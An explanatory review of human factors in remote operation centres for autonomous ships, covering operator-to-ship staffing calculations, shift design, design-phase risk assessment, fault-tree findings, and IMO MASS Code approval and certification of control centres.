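The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* describes a concept in which one operator looks after six ships in quiet open water and inspects each for about ten minutes every hour. Hourly inspections may be enough to find a slowly developing engine fault, but they are a poor way to find a boat that the ship's systems have missed.

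Suppose the boat becomes visible on camera at 3.4 kilometres, 330 seconds before the collision. The manoeuvre takes 120 seconds, and the operator needs 80 seconds to judge the risk, choose a turn and take control. That leaves 130 seconds to notice the boat. An operator who monitors each ship in turn for ten minutes will look at the right one during that period only about one time in five. Monitoring each ship for one minute at a time would raise this to about one in two, if a minute is long enough to spot the boat.

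A risk model is more useful for comparing staffing arrangements. In the earlier calculation, each of six ships needed full attention for 5 per cent of the time. The table extends this to 10 per cent and to two operators, and shows the number of minutes in an eight-hour watch during which at least one ship would have to wait.

| Arrangement | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| One operator for six ships | 16 minutes | 55 minutes |
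| Two operators with three ships each | 7 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Two operators sharing all six | 1 minute | 8 minutes |

Sharing works best because a free operator can help with any ship, but it has drawbacks that the calculation leaves out. Both operators have to know all six ships, and each may assume the other is watching a particular one. A centre could reduce the risk of such a mistake by assigning three ships to each operator and letting them help each other after a clear handover.

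The ranking is the same in both columns, but the waiting times differ. A company that considered a 10-minute wait acceptable could choose fixed groups of three in quiet water but would have to share the ships in busier water. Its choice would also change with more reliable automation, a longer detection range, a better safe state or a schedule that avoids simultaneous port arrivals. The model therefore gives no general safe number of ships per operator. Saghafian and colleagues also call for more research on this ratio.

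Øie and colleagues recommend a limit on the number of ships that operators may steer manually at once. The limit would depend on workload, traffic, weather, the ships' capabilities and the screens. Their centre has one bridge operator and one engine operator on duty for three ships, and they judge that this pair can directly control only one ship at a time.

They add two people for round-the-clock operation. Four people covering two posts would each work twelve hours a day, seven days a week, as many hours as on the six-on, six-off roster aboard the tug Nathan E. Stewart. With a 40-hour week, two continuously staffed posts need 8.4 people, before allowing for holidays and illness.

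To choose between eight-hour and twelve-hour shifts, an analyst would need error rates for each hour of the watch. If operators were late in 2 per cent of takeovers during the first eight hours and 6 per cent during the next four, the average for a twelve-hour shift would be 3.3 per cent. Eight-hour shifts would avoid those last four hours but add a third handover each day, when the outgoing operator might forget to mention a faulty camera. The model can include both effects once someone has measured them.

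A lone bridge operator can't easily take breaks. Øie and colleagues suggest teaching the engine operator to supervise navigation in an emergency and giving anyone who leaves the room a portable alarm. They also recommend keeping an off-duty operator on call nearby. If that person needs 20 minutes to arrive, they can replace a sick colleague but can't help prevent a collision three minutes away. For that, the control room would need a second trained person, or the ships would need a safe state they could hold until help arrives.

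### Bringing the factors into a design review

Designers can apply these findings most cheaply before the ship or the control room is built. Hoem (2022), in *Risk Assessment in the Design phase of Maritime Autonomous Ships*, argues that risk assessment is too often done separately from design and used only to check whether a finished system meets a target. Hoem instead adapts the scenario analysis in CRIOP (Crisis Intervention and Operability), a method from the Norwegian offshore industry for checking control rooms.

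In such an analysis, designers and operators go through an incident step by step and turn each risk-influencing factor into a question about the design. For the fishing boat, they would ask how the operator learns that the automation has no solution, how much time remains and which screen shows the boat. If the only warning is a line in a list of 40 alarms, they can change the screen before it is built.

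Hoem considers accurate numerical risk estimates unfeasible for autonomous ships because there is too little data and the software is too complex. This is a strong objection to claiming that a ship will have one collision in 10,000 voyages, but a weaker one to comparisons such as the staffing table, where doubling the most uncertain input does not change the order of the three arrangements.

Øie and colleagues took a more formal route. Eight people, five of them from DNV, met for two days to identify hazards. The resulting log has 50 entries, and the team used 45 of them to build a fault tree for a failure to avoid a collision. They then looked for measures against the basic causes in the tree and grouped these under four aims:

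- make the navigation systems reliable
- help operators respond correctly when those systems fail
- keep enough people and equipment available to supervise the fleet
- make sure that every ship can enter a minimum risk condition

A designer can trace each measure back to the failure it is meant to prevent. But the four groups aren't numbered in order of priority, so a shipowner with a limited budget would still have to work out which measures prevent the most collisions.

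Neither study documents a case in which a factor model changed a working ship or control centre. Hoem's workshop trial of a prototype interface for an autonomous passenger ferry comes closest. Participants noticed that the project had no emergency plan or alarm philosophy. This finding is useful for design, but the trial was qualitative, so it can't show how many errors a revised interface would prevent. To show that, researchers would have to predict the effect of a change, make the change, and count operators' errors before and after it.

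### Approving the ship and the control centre

The MASS Code makes risk assessment part of the approval process, according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026). The Code applies to individual automated functions even when seafarers are aboard to do other work. IMO expects the same level of safety as on a conventional ship. Because there is so little accident data, a company will have to support its claim to equal safety mainly with analysis, simulation and trials.

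Steamship Mutual's *The MASS Code* lists subjects including system design, software, connectivity and human oversight. Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026) reports that crew aboard and ashore should be able to interpret the system's output, check its decisions and override it. An approval test should include the time this takes, because even a working override button is of little use to an operator with 14 seconds to understand an unfamiliar situation.

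The draft that IMO considered in May also had a chapter on alert management, according to *Comments of substance on document MSC 111/5/6* (2026), by the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS). IMO is separately preparing standards for alerts in ships' engine control rooms, where floods of alarms can overwhelm operators in an emergency. The target date is 2028, according to DNV. Designers of remote operations centres have the same problem, and it grows with the number of ships each centre handles.

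A remote operations centre needs its own certificate from each flag administration whose ships it operates. The draft certificate discussed by IACS included an entry for the centre's remote-control capacity. This entry would be most useful if it stated the conditions, for example three ships in open water but only one in port. The draft also recommended reviewing a ship's planned operation after software changes on the ship or ashore. In the fishing-boat example, an update that delayed the alarm by 30 seconds would add 300 metres to the required detection range.

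Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, propose a shared database of hazards, covering technical failures and human errors, so that analysts don't have to start again for every combination of ship and centre. They derive hazard categories from a general diagram of ship and centre functions, and consider which analysis methods could fill each category.

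This could save work and stop analysts from overlooking known hazards. But a hazard that a centre has under control with one ship may be dangerous with another. If a larger ship needed 300 seconds to get clear instead of 120, the detection range in the example would rise from 3.4 to 5.2 kilometres with the same operator and screens. Each entry would therefore have to include the assumptions about speed, manoeuvring and response time that made the original design acceptable.

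Neurohr and colleagues also describe the Risk-Based Assessment Tool, which EMSA commissioned for autonomous ships. Analysts combine the worst possible outcome of a failure with how exposed the ship is to it and how effective the safeguards are. If the safeguard is a person ashore, the analysts consider that person's response time and workload. This is a practical way to bring human factors into approval, but analysts still need evidence to judge an operator an effective safeguard.

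### When new technology moves the risk

The Nautical Institute, an international body for maritime professionals, published *The evidence, the gaps and the way forward* in 2026 as the first report of its STEER project on how technology affects seafarers. The project drew on academic research, industry reports, casualty investigations and conversations with seafarers. It found that technology often shifts risk instead of eliminating it.

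The Maritime Executive's *Seafarer Experience Must Shape Maritime Technology* (2026) describes a review of 471 casualty cases from 2005 to 2025. In 43.1 per cent of them, at least one human-factor cause involved equipment or working conditions. Technology was the direct cause in only 35 cases, about 7 per cent. Of those 35, 89 per cent also involved failures of safety management and 77 per cent involved inadequate resources. Crews misused, misunderstood or ignored systems more often than hardware failed.

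These figures support involving operators in design and training them properly on each system. They don't show whether technology makes ships safer overall, because a casualty review leaves out the accidents that technology prevented. The 89 per cent should also be compared with the rate in the other 436 cases, in which safety management may have failed just as often.

The idea of shifted risk nevertheless applies to several of the measures above, including early alarms and a fleet-wide stop. To judge whether a change is worthwhile, a control centre has to count the errors the change introduces as well as those it prevents. Suppose a confirmation step stops five commands a year from going to the wrong ship but makes eight takeovers late. If the two kinds of error are equally dangerous, the centre should remove the step or find a faster way to confirm which ship the operator is controlling.
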